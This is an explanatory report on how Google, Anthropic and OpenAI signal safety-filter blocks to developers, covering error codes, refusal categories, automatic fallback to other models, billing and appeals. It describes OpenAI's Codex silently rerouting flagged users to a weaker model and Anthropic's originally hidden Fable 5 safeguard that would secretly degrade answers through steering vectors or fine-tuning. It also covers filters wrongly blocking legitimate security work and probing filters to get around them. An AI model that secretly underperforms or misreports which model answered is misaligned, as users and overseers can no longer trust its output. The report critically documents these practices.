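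The trace can also identify the guardrail. AWS's *GuardrailAssessment* lists the guardrail's version, origin and owner among the available details, which helps when one team in a company writes the rules and another team's application triggers them. But Bedrock's openness gives the ownership argument only limited support. Amazon reveals little by explaining a customer's own rules to that customer, so the trace is weak evidence of how much a provider could safely reveal about its own rules.

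### The newer API has clearer errors and no scores

As of June 2026, Google recommends a newer interface for all new projects but still fully supports `generateContent`, according to its *Interactions API*. The newer API returns an HTTP 400 error when a safety filter blocks either the input or the output. That error would have been hard for an application like Zed to miss.

The error gives less detail than the older API can provide. Google's sample has the code `safety` and a message that includes the phrase "harmful content" and a request to modify the input and retry. The same code covers blocked inputs and blocked outputs and does not identify the category. The codes for jailbreak attempts, prohibited content and blocklisted terms show that the problem was in the input. Google's technical reference, *Gemini Interactions API*, has no field for safety scores.

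Developers can find some of the missing detail manually in Google AI Studio, a website for trying out prompts. Holding the pointer over the "Content blocked" message shows the category and the probability. This may help someone investigate a single prompt, but a program that needs to count blocks by category can't use it.

The new codes resolve part of the confusion around `OTHER`. An unsupported language now has its own code, `language`, so a developer who receives it knows to translate the prompt, but the vague `content_blocked` remains.

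Developers get more helpful errors for malformed requests than for safety blocks. *Interactions API*, Çevik and Schmid's blog post announcing the general release, lists errors that "pinpoint the exact field" among the improvements. The new status code for safety blocks, 400, creates the same ambiguity as in Azure. Google's troubleshooting guide rightly advises against retrying 400 errors, but attributes them to problems such as invalid keys and bad syntax.

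### Missing images and numeric codes

Image models such as Google's Imagen can return several images at once, so a filter may block only some of them. Google's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* gives an example in which a developer asks for four images and the filter blocks two. By default, the response contains only the other two images, with no error or empty slot, so the developer has to count the images to notice the block.

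Google's documentation explains that receiving fewer images than requested means a filter blocked something, but a developer who has not read it might suspect the code that requests or saves the images. If the application asks for one image at a time, a block would presumably leave an empty list.

The `includeRaiReason` option (RAI stands for "responsible AI") makes the API report these blocks, in a form that depends on the model version. In one of Google's samples, each missing image has the numeric support code 56562880, which a published table lists as violence in an output image. In another, the developer gets a single message that the current threshold filtered out two images and that Google does not charge for blocked images, but no reason for the blocks.

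A separate option, `includeSafetyAttributes`, returns scores in categories such as violence, politics and health for the prompt and for each image that passed. It returns no scores for blocked images, which are the ones that need explaining. Google also withholds some internal filters' scores. The filters ignore some categories, including health, so scores in those categories don't relate to a block.

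Google's support codes, which it also uses for its video model, Veo, can be quite informative. One sample error contains only a general notice that the input image violates usage guidelines, followed by the code 15236754. The table defines this code as a photorealistic image of a prominent person, so the developer knows to try a different photograph. Many categories have separate codes for prompts and images, so the developer can also tell which of the two was blocked.

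Other codes are less helpful. A sample error for a blocked Imagen prompt has the code 42876398, which means "miscellaneous safety issues" and is no more informative than `OTHER`. The code appears inside a long debugging string, and the error's status is `INVALID_ARGUMENT`, which Google also uses for typos and missing fields. At least one code, 64151117, means a celebrity or a child in the Imagen table but a general safety violation in Veo's, so a program that translates the codes needs a separate table for each model.

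Google's documentation for Gemini's image generation clearly distinguishes model refusals from filter blocks. If the model itself refuses, the developer usually gets a text explanation and the finish reason `STOP`, as with any completed answer. If a filter intervenes, the response has a block reason or a finish reason such as `IMAGE_SAFETY`. A program can therefore tell the two apart without interpreting the text.

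Developers may still not know whether Google charges them for a blocked request. In the forum thread *Veo 3.1 Fast*, a developer asked which status code Veo returns, and whether Google charges, when a filter blocks the prompt, the finished video or only part of the video. The developer had found no answer in the usage guidelines, and nobody replied.

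## Anthropic: a safety block reported as a successful response

When a safety filter blocks a request to one of Anthropic's Claude models, the API returns HTTP status 200, the code for success, and the stop reason `refusal`. Google's older Gemini API also reports blocks with a 200. Anthropic adds a policy category, can pass the blocked request to another model, and publishes rules for when it charges. As of November 2026, this format covers Anthropic's recent models, from the small Claude Haiku 5.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest generally available model.

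### What the response contains

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* includes a sample refusal. The list that would normally hold the answer is empty, and an object called `stop_details` contains a category, here `cyber`, and an explanation, which is one sentence about possible cyber harm. The sample also counts 412 input tokens and no output tokens. (Tokens are the word fragments in which AI companies measure and bill text.)

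The category is for programs to read. Anthropic tells developers to display the explanation to people but not to parse it, because the wording can change. It already differs in AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*, a guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud. There, the explanation for the same category mentions "restrictions on violative cyber content", so a program that searched for "cyber harm" would miss it.

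There are five named categories:

| Category | What the request appears to involve | Charge if refused before any output |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Malware, exploits or other cyber harm | No |
| `bio` | Biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Help with developing competing AI models, which Anthropic's terms restrict | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Getting the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer | Yes |
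| `general_harms` | Any other area of the usage policy | No |

Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger every category except `reasoning_extraction`, for which it gives no such warning.

If a refusal fits none of the five categories, the category and explanation are both null, so the developer learns only that a block occurred. Anthropic describes null as a normal, permanent value, so developers have no reason to wait for the field to fill in or to report a bug. It is unclear how these refusals differ from those labeled `general_harms`, which is already a catch-all.

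The response was much less informative in early 2026. As of May, Anthropic told developers that refusals came with no message and that they had to write their own. On 28 May, the company documented `stop_details` with two categories, `cyber` and `bio`, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). It added `reasoning_extraction` on 9 June with the launch of Claude Fable 5. It added `frontier_llm` after apologising, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), for making that safeguard invisible.

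The developer's own code often causes a `reasoning_extraction` block, so searching the code is the right response, which is rare for a safety block. Typical triggers are an instruction to fill in a scratchpad before answering and a JSON format with a field named `reasoning`. The wording may be in a tool description or in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), so an end user with an ordinary question can get a refusal every time. Anthropic recommends changing the prompt instead of trying another model, and reading the reasoning from a separate summary that the API can provide.

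### Three ways to decline a request

A filter is not the only thing that can stop a request. Anthropic lists three formats:

| Cause | What the developer receives |
|---|---|
| A safety filter intervenes | Status 200 with the stop reason `refusal` |
| The input fails a validation or copyright check | A 400 error |
| The model itself declines | An ordinary text answer |

The copyright check creates the same ambiguity as Azure's errors, and a program that handles every `refusal` correctly will still miss this block.

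Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about whether the model's own refusals also produce the stop reason `refusal`. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, an Anthropic guide from the day of the model's launch, write that they do. If so, a null category could sometimes mean that the model declined and no filter was involved. The documentation is newer than the guide and has had the same three formats since at least May, so it is probably more reliable. Developers can avoid the question by checking for `refusal` without assuming that a filter caused it.

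In May, Anthropic wrote that future versions of the API would use `refusal` for all three causes. By late November the formats were still separate, and the plan no longer appeared on the documentation page.

In Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs a developer's AI agents, a refused turn can have the stop reason `end_turn`, which normally marks a complete answer. According to Anthropic, the refusal may then show up only in `stop_details`. But that object can also be null on a refused turn, so developers have to check both the stop reason and `stop_details`.

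### What a 200 hides

Reporting a block as a success with a stop reason works whether the block comes before or after streaming begins. It also prevents pointless retries, so the blocked question in the household chemicals example would take one request instead of twelve.

The drawback is that many monitoring tools count errors, and Anthropic warns that these tools will not show refusals. If a change to the filter suddenly blocked a third of an application's requests, the error rate would stay the same while a third of the answers came back blank. Anthropic recommends logging each refusal and each answer from a fallback model as separate events, and setting an alert on the gap between the two counts.

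Batches make the problem easier to overlook. A developer can submit thousands of requests to be processed in the background, and a refused item comes back with the result type `succeeded`. A team that checks only for failed items would conclude that the whole batch had worked, and might not notice the missing answers until someone used the data. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warned that `stop_details` might be null in batch results, so developers could find out that a filter had blocked an item but not why. Batch results now have the same details as other responses.

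An empty answer is not a reliable sign of a refusal either. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, Claude sometimes returns no content with the stop reason `end_turn`, often because the developer's program added text straight after a tool's result. The developer fixes this by sending the tool's result alone. A program that treats every empty answer as a safety block would misdiagnose this case. If the program reads the first item of an answer without checking that there is one, it would crash on any empty answer, whether or not it was a refusal, and the crash would look like a bug in the developer's code.

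Developers also have to update existing software to handle the new stop reason. The code editor Zed, which later fixed its handling of Gemini's blocks, added support for `refusal` in May 2025 (Zed, 2025). According to the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), its evaluation software, Inspect, converts a final refusal to `content_filter`. Azure uses the same label, so a researcher comparing Anthropic's models with those on Azure can count blocks with one check.

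Developers need a way to test how their applications handle refusals without writing a harmful prompt. In September 2025, Anthropic documented a test string for this purpose. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, reports that the string had stopped working by May 2026, after it proved open to misuse. Developers can still feed the sample refusal from the documentation to their own code, which tests the handling without involving the filter.

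### Fallback, step by step

Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model, so when one Claude model's filter blocks a request, another model can usually answer it. The API can retry the request on another model automatically if the request includes a `fallbacks` setting, which is still in beta. The developer either names up to three models or, since July 2026, uses `default` to let Anthropic choose.

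1. A safety filter declines the request. Nothing else triggers the fallback, and the API returns rate limits, overloads and server errors as usual.
2. The API selects another model. In default mode, it uses the one that Anthropic recommends for the category. If there is no recommendation, the refusal stands.
3. The API runs the same request on that model, within the same call.
4. If the second model answers, the response's `model` field gives its name. A `fallback` block in the content marks the switch, with the names of both models and the category of the refusal.
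5. If every model declines, the developer receives the last refusal.

In Anthropic's sample, the developer requests Claude Fable 5, the filter blocks the request under the category `cyber`, and Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The `usage.iterations` list records both attempts and their token counts. In the June version, the `fallback` block held only the models' names, so when the fallback succeeded, the developer did not learn why the filter had blocked the request.

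A filter can also intervene partway through an answer. If the response is being streamed, the second model continues from the text already sent. Otherwise, the API drops the partial text and the second model starts the answer over.

The API discloses the switch to the developer. End users learn of it only if the application tells them.

The disclosure also helps people who test models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how two firms scored Fable 5. Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in its main index, and published scores that blended the two models' answers. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. If the switch had been invisible, both firms would have credited Opus 4.8's answers to Fable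 5.

If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the API skips it and returns the original refusal, with the name of a model to try directly. An application might therefore receive many more refusals at its busiest hour, even if the filter flags the same share of requests as at other times.

Developers must include the setting in every request because it can't be turned on for a whole account. Bricken and colleagues advise checking features such as retry buttons, which often build their own requests and can leave the setting out. The same applies to subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. Anthropic's servers don't offer this fallback for Claude Haiku 5.5, so developers who use that model have to make the second attempt from their own code.

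### Why the marker can disappear

For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends further requests in that conversation straight to the model that answered, because the earlier turns that the application resends would probably trigger the filter again. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. To recognise the conversation, the API stores a hash of it, a kind of fingerprint, rather than the messages themselves.

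These later turns have no `fallback` block because no model declined. The block marks where one model declined and another took over.

Suppose an application displays "answered by a backup model" whenever it finds the block. Opus 4.8 wrote both answers, but the end user sees this notice only after the first and would reasonably assume that Fable 5 wrote the second. The second response's `model` field does name Opus 4.8, and its `usage.iterations` list has a fallback entry but none for Fable 5. Bricken and colleagues recommend that list as the reliable check. The developer can't assume that the fallback model will stay in use for the full hour, because the API may try the original model again at any time.

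In June, sticky routing applied only to non-streaming requests. It now applies to streaming requests too, so a chat application that streams its answers and checks only for the block could have stopped showing its notice without any change to its code.

### What a refusal costs

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for refusals that came before any output. On 24 September, according to its release notes, it resumed charging for them in three categories where it measures "low volumes of false positives": `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction`. Anthropic says the charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. If the filter stops an answer partway, Anthropic charges for the input and the text already written, whatever the category.

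According to Anthropic, under the June rules a refusal before any output was free, did not count towards the account's rate limits, and normally came with a category. These terms made it easier to probe the filter. Refusals now count towards the limits even when they are free.

Take a teaching application that sends a 20,000-token laboratory manual to Claude Fable 5.1, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. The answer would be 1,000 tokens long. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives that model's prices as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Opus 4.8 costs half as much. Without streaming or caching, the possible costs are:

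| What happens | Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 answers | $0.25 | – | $0.25 |
| Filter blocks as `cyber`, before any output | $0 | $0.125 | $0.125 |
| Filter blocks as `bio`, before any output | $0.20 | $0.125 | $0.325 |
| Filter blocks after 400 tokens, in any category | $0.22 | $0.125 | $0.345 |

In the `bio` case, the developer pays $0.20 for the 20,000 tokens sent to Fable 5.1, which writes nothing, then $0.10 to send the same input to Opus 4.8 and $0.025 for its answer. If the manual is harmless, the developer has paid 30 per cent more than Fable 5.1's answer would have cost, for an answer from a weaker model. If the filter had labelled the same manual `cyber`, the developer would have paid half the normal price.

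Caching adds another cost. Providers can store the start of a long conversation to make it cheaper to process next time, but each model has its own store. Storing the manual for Opus 4.8 would cost $0.125, while reading it from an existing store would cost $0.01. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund of this difference, which the API applies automatically when it runs the fallback itself. The refund doesn't cover the charge for the refused request.

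Developers who write their own retry have to claim the credit within five minutes, with a request that matches the original. This retry can return real 400 errors. If an optional header differs between the two requests, the error message attributes the error to the request body, even if the body is identical. Another 400 means the credit is temporarily unavailable and the developer should send the same request again, although the usual advice for a 400 is not to resend the request unchanged.

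### Who bears the cost of a mistake

Who pays for a blocked request depends on how often Anthropic believes the filter is wrong. For `cyber`, `general_harms` and refusals without a category, Anthropic covers the cost when the filter mistakenly blocks a request before any output. In the other three categories, the developer pays even when the block is a mistake.

That is a reasonable principle, but outsiders can't check how well Anthropic applies it. A filter can have a low volume of false positives and still have a high rate. If it blocked 100 requests in a month and 50 were harmless, the volume would be low, but half of the charges would be wrong. Anthropic has not published the figures behind its choice, though it says the list may change as it continues to measure.

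The inclusion of `bio` is the most surprising. At the launch of Fable 5, Bricken and colleagues described the safeguards as deliberately conservative, with a fallback for every topic related to biology and cybersecurity. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all questions in both fields. Fortune (2026) quoted Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions with the release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The charges resumed about three weeks later, and the filter may have improved enough by then to justify them. What Anthropic counts as a false positive also matters. A filter meant to stop all advanced biology works as designed when it blocks a harmless question,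 but the person who asked would still call that a mistake.

The charge deters long, honest requests more than short probes. At Fable 5.1's price, 10,000 refused probes of 500 tokens each cost $50, as much as 250 refusals of the laboratory manual. A million probes would cost $5,000, which might deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded company. The rate limits, which now apply to every refusal, probably slow large-scale probing more than the price does.

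Developers also pay for their end users' requests. In October, Anthropic introduced user profiles, which let a platform identify the customer behind each request. Anthropic can then restrict or ban that customer instead of the platform's whole organisation. The platform still pays for refused requests, so it has a reason to limit how many one person can send.

Developers are worst off when their own prompt triggers `reasoning_extraction`. The API may refuse every request and still charge for it, the default fallback does not help, and the error rate stays flat. A team that doesn't track refusals might not notice the problem until it sees the bill.

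## OpenAI: rerouting in Codex and named errors in the API

In February 2026, some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, selected GPT-5.3-Codex, then the company's most capable coding model. When a safety filter flagged their activity, Codex rerouted their requests to the older and weaker GPT-5.2, at first without displaying a notice. OpenAI discloses more in its API, which returns a named error when its cybersecurity filter blocks a request.

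### How one user found the switch

A subscriber to the Codex Pro plan described the problem on the forum Hacker News, in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The subscriber had been working since the morning of 12 February, and in the afternoon Codex suddenly became much slower and had a "very different feeling". The subscriber turned on the trace logs, which record the server's messages in detail, and found `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` in the model field.

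Nothing else in that log entry indicated a filter. The status was `completed`, and the fields for errors and incomplete answers were both null, so monitoring software would have counted the response as an ordinary success. Anthropic's fallback also puts the second model's name in the response, but it normally adds a marker for the switch.

The slowness alone proved little, because a busy server and a rerouted request can look the same from the outside. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user found the new model about three times slower than its predecessor and wondered whether the servers were overloaded.

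OpenAI offered to restore access to GPT-5.3-Codex for people who verified their identity. The Hacker News user verified theirs, but reported that the rerouting had returned. By then, this user could quickly recognise it from the answers, but someone with easier tasks or less experience of the model might never have noticed.

### What OpenAI had announced

OpenAI had disclosed the rerouting in advance, but only briefly and in a long technical document. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, lists "routing some high-risk traffic to a less capable model" among measures against attackers. It does not name GPT-5.2 or commit OpenAI to notifying the people affected.

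*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026), a shorter announcement from the same day, said the new safeguards might affect developers doing security work while OpenAI calibrated its classifiers, but it did not mention a change of model. Developers who had read only this announcement might have expected refusals or errors, and would have had no reason to check which model was answering.

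The filter had two stages. A fast classifier checked whether a conversation was about cybersecurity. If it was, a second model assessed how dangerous the content was, separating ordinary security work from advanced attack techniques and plainly harmful actions such as stealing credentials. OpenAI used the results to reroute some traffic and record risky activity on each account.

OpenAI also tested the second stage on a set of deliberately difficult examples. Only 37.1 per cent of the prompts and 24.1 per cent of the answers that the filter flagged belonged in the risky categories, and the rest were false positives. These figures don't measure how often the filter wrongly flagged ordinary users, because the test set consisted largely of borderline cases and attacks that had beaten an earlier version. OpenAI had chosen to catch as many dangerous requests as possible, and warned that the safeguards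 would sometimes block low-risk work.

### When the filter itself has a bug

A filter can misjudge a prompt while running as its designers intended, but the February episode may also have involved an ordinary software fault. According to one user at the time, a bug had made OpenAI's system flag people for cyber abuse without cause, and OpenAI had apparently fixed it, so most of those affected did not need to do anything.

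That account is second-hand. The system card and the announcement came out before the episode. OpenAI's current pages on its safety checks don't confirm the bug or give the number of people affected, so the scale of the problem is unclear.

If the account is right, these users were affected by a bug in the filter, so the cause was both a filter and a bug. The usual advice for a safety block would have been wrong, because they only needed to wait for OpenAI to repair the filter. Users who blamed their prompts would have reworded them unnecessarily, and others might have gone through an identity check to lift a restriction that OpenAI was about to remove.

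Even a clear notice would have only partly helped them. OpenAI could have told them that a safety filter had rerouted the request, but not that the filter was faulty until the company had found the fault. A public incident report, like those providers publish for outages, is a better place for that information than an error code.

The software that warns users can have faults too. By 17 February, the Codex program on users' computers could check whether the server had answered with a lesser model. It looked for the model's name in both the header and body of the response. That day, the developer Shijie Rao removed the body check to reduce false positives, according to *Commit graph*, a copy of the project's code history. Until then, Codex could apparently have wrongly detected a downgrade.

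This matters for the Hacker News report because that user had found the model's name in the body. The false positives probably came from small naming differences, since the body can contain a dated name where the program expects a short one. But a date at the end would not explain why the log showed 5.2 instead of 5.3. The user had also noticed the change before looking at the logs, so the report is still fairly good evidence of rerouting.

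### Notices in Codex

In a statement quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI said it planned to add notices about the rerouting to every version of Codex. The notices would link to Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for verified security professionals.

The date of the first notice is uncertain. The check for a downgrade was in the code by 17 February, the day the Codex developers added a `safety-check` label for sorting bug reports. Notices had appeared by April 2026. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* quotes a banner telling users that their conversations had multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk and that responses might take longer. The quoted text mentions the delay but not the switch to a weaker model, which mattered more to anyone relying on the code. Users still had to check the model field to confirm a switch.

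The rerouting now affected people who had chosen newer models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Vaughan lists several false positives that users had reported on the project's issue tracker. One user had been reorganising a user interface, another preparing an entry for a machine-learning competition, and a third working on a video downloader that used their own browser cookies. Users could report such mistakes with the `/feedback` command, but doing so did not immediately restore the original model.

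Vaughan also points out that companies may need to know which model wrote their code. A company could find the switch in Codex's session files, but a record based only on the team's chosen settings would name the wrong model.

### Named errors in the API

The February rerouting mainly affected people who used Codex through a ChatGPT subscription, because OpenAI held back full API access to GPT-5.3-Codex at launch, as Fortune (2026) reported. But OpenAI had already described an error for API developers, with the code `cyber_policy`, so it was planning an explicit signal for the API in the same month that it rerouted Codex users without one.

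As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* applies this error to API models with high or critical cybersecurity capability. Other safety measures have their own signals:

| What the developer receives | What it means | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber_policy` on one request | The filter found this request suspicious | The developer changes or drops the request |
| `cyber_policy` on every request to these models | OpenAI has suspended access after repeated suspicious activity | The seven-day period ends, or support restores access |
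| An error and a warning email | The organisation has repeatedly sent high-risk requests to GPT-5 | The risky requests stop before the deadline |
| `identifier blocked` | OpenAI has blocked one end user for a policy violation | OpenAI cannot currently reverse it |

The first row applies only to customers with zero data retention, meaning OpenAI does not store the content of their requests. For everyone else, OpenAI monitors activity over time and returns `cyber_policy` once it has suspended access. It can also suspend customers with zero data retention, but the filter can block single requests from them too. OpenAI does not explain the difference. Presumably it has to act on each of these requests immediately because it can't review the text later.

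For customers with zero data retention, the same code thus covers both a blocked request and a suspended account. A code-review tool might get `cyber_policy` after sending a login page to the model. If the filter blocked the page, the developer can remove the suspicious part, but if OpenAI has suspended the account, no change to the prompt will help. The developer can check which happened by sending a harmless request, such as sorting a list of names. If that also fails with `cyber_policy`, the cause is almost certainly a suspension.

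A second error code would save the developer this test. It would reveal little to an attacker, who can run the same test just as easily.

When the API streams an answer, the `cyber_policy` error can arrive in the stream after some of the text. A coding tool then has to mark or discard the unfinished code, because a function that stops halfway may look like the model's mistake.

### One end user or everyone

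A suspension can affect one end user or a developer's whole organisation, depending partly on the safety identifier, a stable label for each end user that the developer can include with every request. OpenAI encourages developers to use these identifiers but does not require them. It recommends creating them by hashing the user's email address or internal ID, to avoid sending personal information.

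Suppose a programming course has 5,000 students, and one of them uses its AI tutor to attack a website. If the course sends no identifiers, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation, and all 5,000 students would lose access to the model. If the course does send identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only the student responsible, after human review and warnings.

The application also needs to explain the error carefully. If it shows "your question broke the rules" for every `cyber_policy` error, the other 4,999 students would also see that accusation when the organisation is suspended. A message that the service is temporarily restricted would be accurate for all of them.

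Identifiers don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs or sessions. The course has to send the same identifier with image requests if it adds image generation, and with each new voice session. Otherwise OpenAI can't trace misuse of those features to a particular student. Developers can also have warnings about an identifier sent to their support team, which gives them a chance to investigate before OpenAI blocks someone.

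The `identifier blocked` error is more severe than a suspension. OpenAI uses it when it has high confidence in a violation, and the person then gets the error on every later GPT-5 request. According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI currently restricts identifiers for suspicious biology or chemistry activity. An organisation suspended for suspected hacking can therefore regain access within a week, but a biology student blocked by mistake has no prospect of doing so. The error makes the cause clear, but that is little help to someone who can't reverse the decision.

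### Warnings, seven days and appeals

Under OpenAI's general rules for GPT-5, developers usually get seven days between a warning and the loss of access, but under its cybersecurity rules, seven days appears to be the length of the suspension itself. A developer who confuses the two might expect a week to fix the problem when OpenAI has already cut off access.

*My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email* describes a warning that gave the user too little information to work out which activity had triggered it. The user had been using Codex for ordinary web pages and, most recently, an HTML and CSS editor. A warning this vague would be even harder to investigate in an organisation with thousands of users.

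VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), drawing on reporting by 404 Media, describes how Codex users were warned and banned for "cyber abuse" while examining the software in their own devices. One had been reverse engineering Samsung smart TVs. Users began reporting bans on 12 October 2026. Two weeks later, an OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and said the company would fix the problem. OpenAI allows this kind of work, so the accusations of abuse in these cases could themselves be errors.

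Some researchers who study what their devices send to manufacturers have since been moving to open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers without OpenAI's filters. The mistaken blocks have therefore pushed legitimate users to models OpenAI can't monitor, and haven't made their work any safer.

Developers who think OpenAI has wrongly limited their API access under the cybersecurity rules can ask support to restore it before the seven days are over. Those who regularly do security work can apply for Trusted Access, but the approval covers only specific people, projects and models. A company with a managed workspace can't extend its approval to customers, so it would not protect them from false positives in a security product.

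### When no text arrives

When OpenAI delays a streamed answer for extra checks and the checks fail, no text arrives. OpenAI's *Safety checks* does not specify an error for this case, so developers may get an error event, or the connection may close without one.

The delay also makes it hard to set a time limit. Suppose the household chemicals application retries after ten seconds without text. If an extra check takes twelve seconds, the application abandons a request that was about to succeed, and the new request may trigger another check. The end user sees what looks like an outage, although the service and the question are both fine.

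If the check fails and no error arrives, a program that assumes the connection dropped will resend a request that OpenAI has just stopped. Until OpenAI documents a clear signal, developers can reduce the damage by waiting longer for the first word and limiting retries. They can also tell the end user that no answer arrived, without guessing why.

With a short error code for a failed check, developers would know that a filter, not a bug, had blocked the request. OpenAI already returns `cyber_policy` for suspicious requests from some customers, so it evidently accepts that developers may learn when a filter has acted. The missing text is already a strong hint to anyone deliberately testing the filter, while an honest developer is more likely to suspect a network problem.

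### The notices for GPT-5.6

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added new messages about these checks. When an extra check starts, Codex tells the user that the request needs more time and may offer a faster model. If the filter then blocks the answer, the user sees "This content can't be shown". OpenAI's help page for the messages, written before GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT, gives two possible reasons for a check. Either the current request or response triggered it, or the account has recently sent many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology.

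In the second case, OpenAI may temporarily check every request to Sol and Terra, two of the GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. A security engineer who has been analysing malware might therefore see the notice after asking Codex to rename a variable. Changing that request wouldn't help, because the account's recent history triggered the check. The checks have no fixed duration, and further risky activity can extend them. OpenAI also planned to apply them across Codex and ChatGPT, so work in one could slow down the other.

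OpenAI cautions that a notice does not by itself mean it has found a policy violation. Even a blocked answer is only the result of an automated check. Without this caution, employers and schools might treat a notice as proof of misconduct.

The new wording is less specific than the old. Earlier messages referred to possible cybersecurity or biological safety risks, so users knew which policy area was involved. The GPT-5.6 message mentions safety checks without naming a subject, and users could mistake "This content can't be shown" for a display error. OpenAI had good reason to drop the old phrase "multiple flags", which sounded like an accusation, but it could still have named the subject with a message such as "This request needs an extra cybersecurity check".

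The choice of model is clearer than it was in February. If Codex offers to retry with a faster model, the user can either wait or accept an answer from GPT-5.6 Luna, which is less capable and does not use these extra checks. OpenAI promises that Codex will not silently switch models "through this control", which is narrower than a promise never to reroute a request without notice.

These messages are mainly useful to people looking at a screen. An API request can also take longer during a check, but the help page lists no field a program could use to tell this delay from one caused by a slow server. A developer who wants to show a similar notice has to guess from the waiting time.

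When a request is blocked even though OpenAI's policies allow it, the help page recommends a narrower prompt with a defensive purpose and no unnecessary details about how to carry out an attack. It warns that rewording does not make a prohibited request acceptable or guarantee an answer. Users can report a bad response with a thumbs-down button, but this doesn't immediately lift checks on the account.

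If the filter repeatedly blocks harmless or authorised work, OpenAI advises contacting support with the exact message, the model and product, the time and time zone, the request ID if available, and a short description of the task without sensitive information. Developers who replace OpenAI's messages with their own should save the originals in their logs, because an end user reporting a mistaken block may have only a generic message such as "something went wrong" to send.

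## Claude Fable 5: safeguards that were meant to be invisible

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with one safeguard that it meant to hide from users. People who asked for help developing frontier language models, the most capable kind, would get deliberately weaker answers without being told. AI researchers objected loudly, and within two days Anthropic apologised and announced a visible fallback instead. It also explained why it had chosen to hide the safeguard, so outsiders can assess its reasoning.

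### What the system card disclosed

Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. The two share the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. Anthropic's launch post described those for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's outputs). When one of these filters flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

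The post did not mention the safeguard for frontier development. That appeared on page 13 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a 319-page document on its risks and test results. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the original. It covered work such as building pretraining pipelines (the systems for a model's first and largest round of training), spreading training across many machines, and designing chips for machine learning. The safeguards "will not be visible to the user", Anthropic wrote, and Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Anthropic gave three examples of how it could weaken the answers:

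- Prompt modification changes the text of a request before the model processes it.
- Steering vectors are sets of numbers that software adds to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest alone, which can produce a variant that is worse at one kind of task.

The safeguard weakened Fable 5's own answers, and the documentation mentioned it. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly describes it as an undocumented switch to a lesser model. Whether the model was switched matters to anyone trying to detect the safeguard. In February, a Codex user had discovered OpenAI's rerouting by reading the model's name in a log, but a log of a weakened Fable 5 answer would have correctly named Fable 5.

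Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. Within those organisations, the share could have been much higher. If they sent an average amount of traffic and nearly all the flagged requests came from them, Anthropic would have been weakening its responses to at least 30 per cent of their requests. AI companies probably send more traffic than the average customer, so the true share was likely lower, but the safeguard could still have affected a large part of someone's work.

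The launch post also said that more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Silently weakened sessions also involved no fallback, so a researcher who had read only the launch post would have expected full performance from them.

### Objections to the secrecy and to the restriction

Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected mainly to the restriction itself, an objection that notifying users would not answer. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a post in which he argued that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried. He argued that the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*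 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he proposed that the lab with the best model agree not to use it for frontier work, while everyone else has access.

Zvi Mowshowitz took almost the opposite view in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to stop rivals from using the model to build competing ones, but he called the secrecy a serious mistake because users would start to fear that Anthropic was quietly altering their requests under rules they couldn't see.

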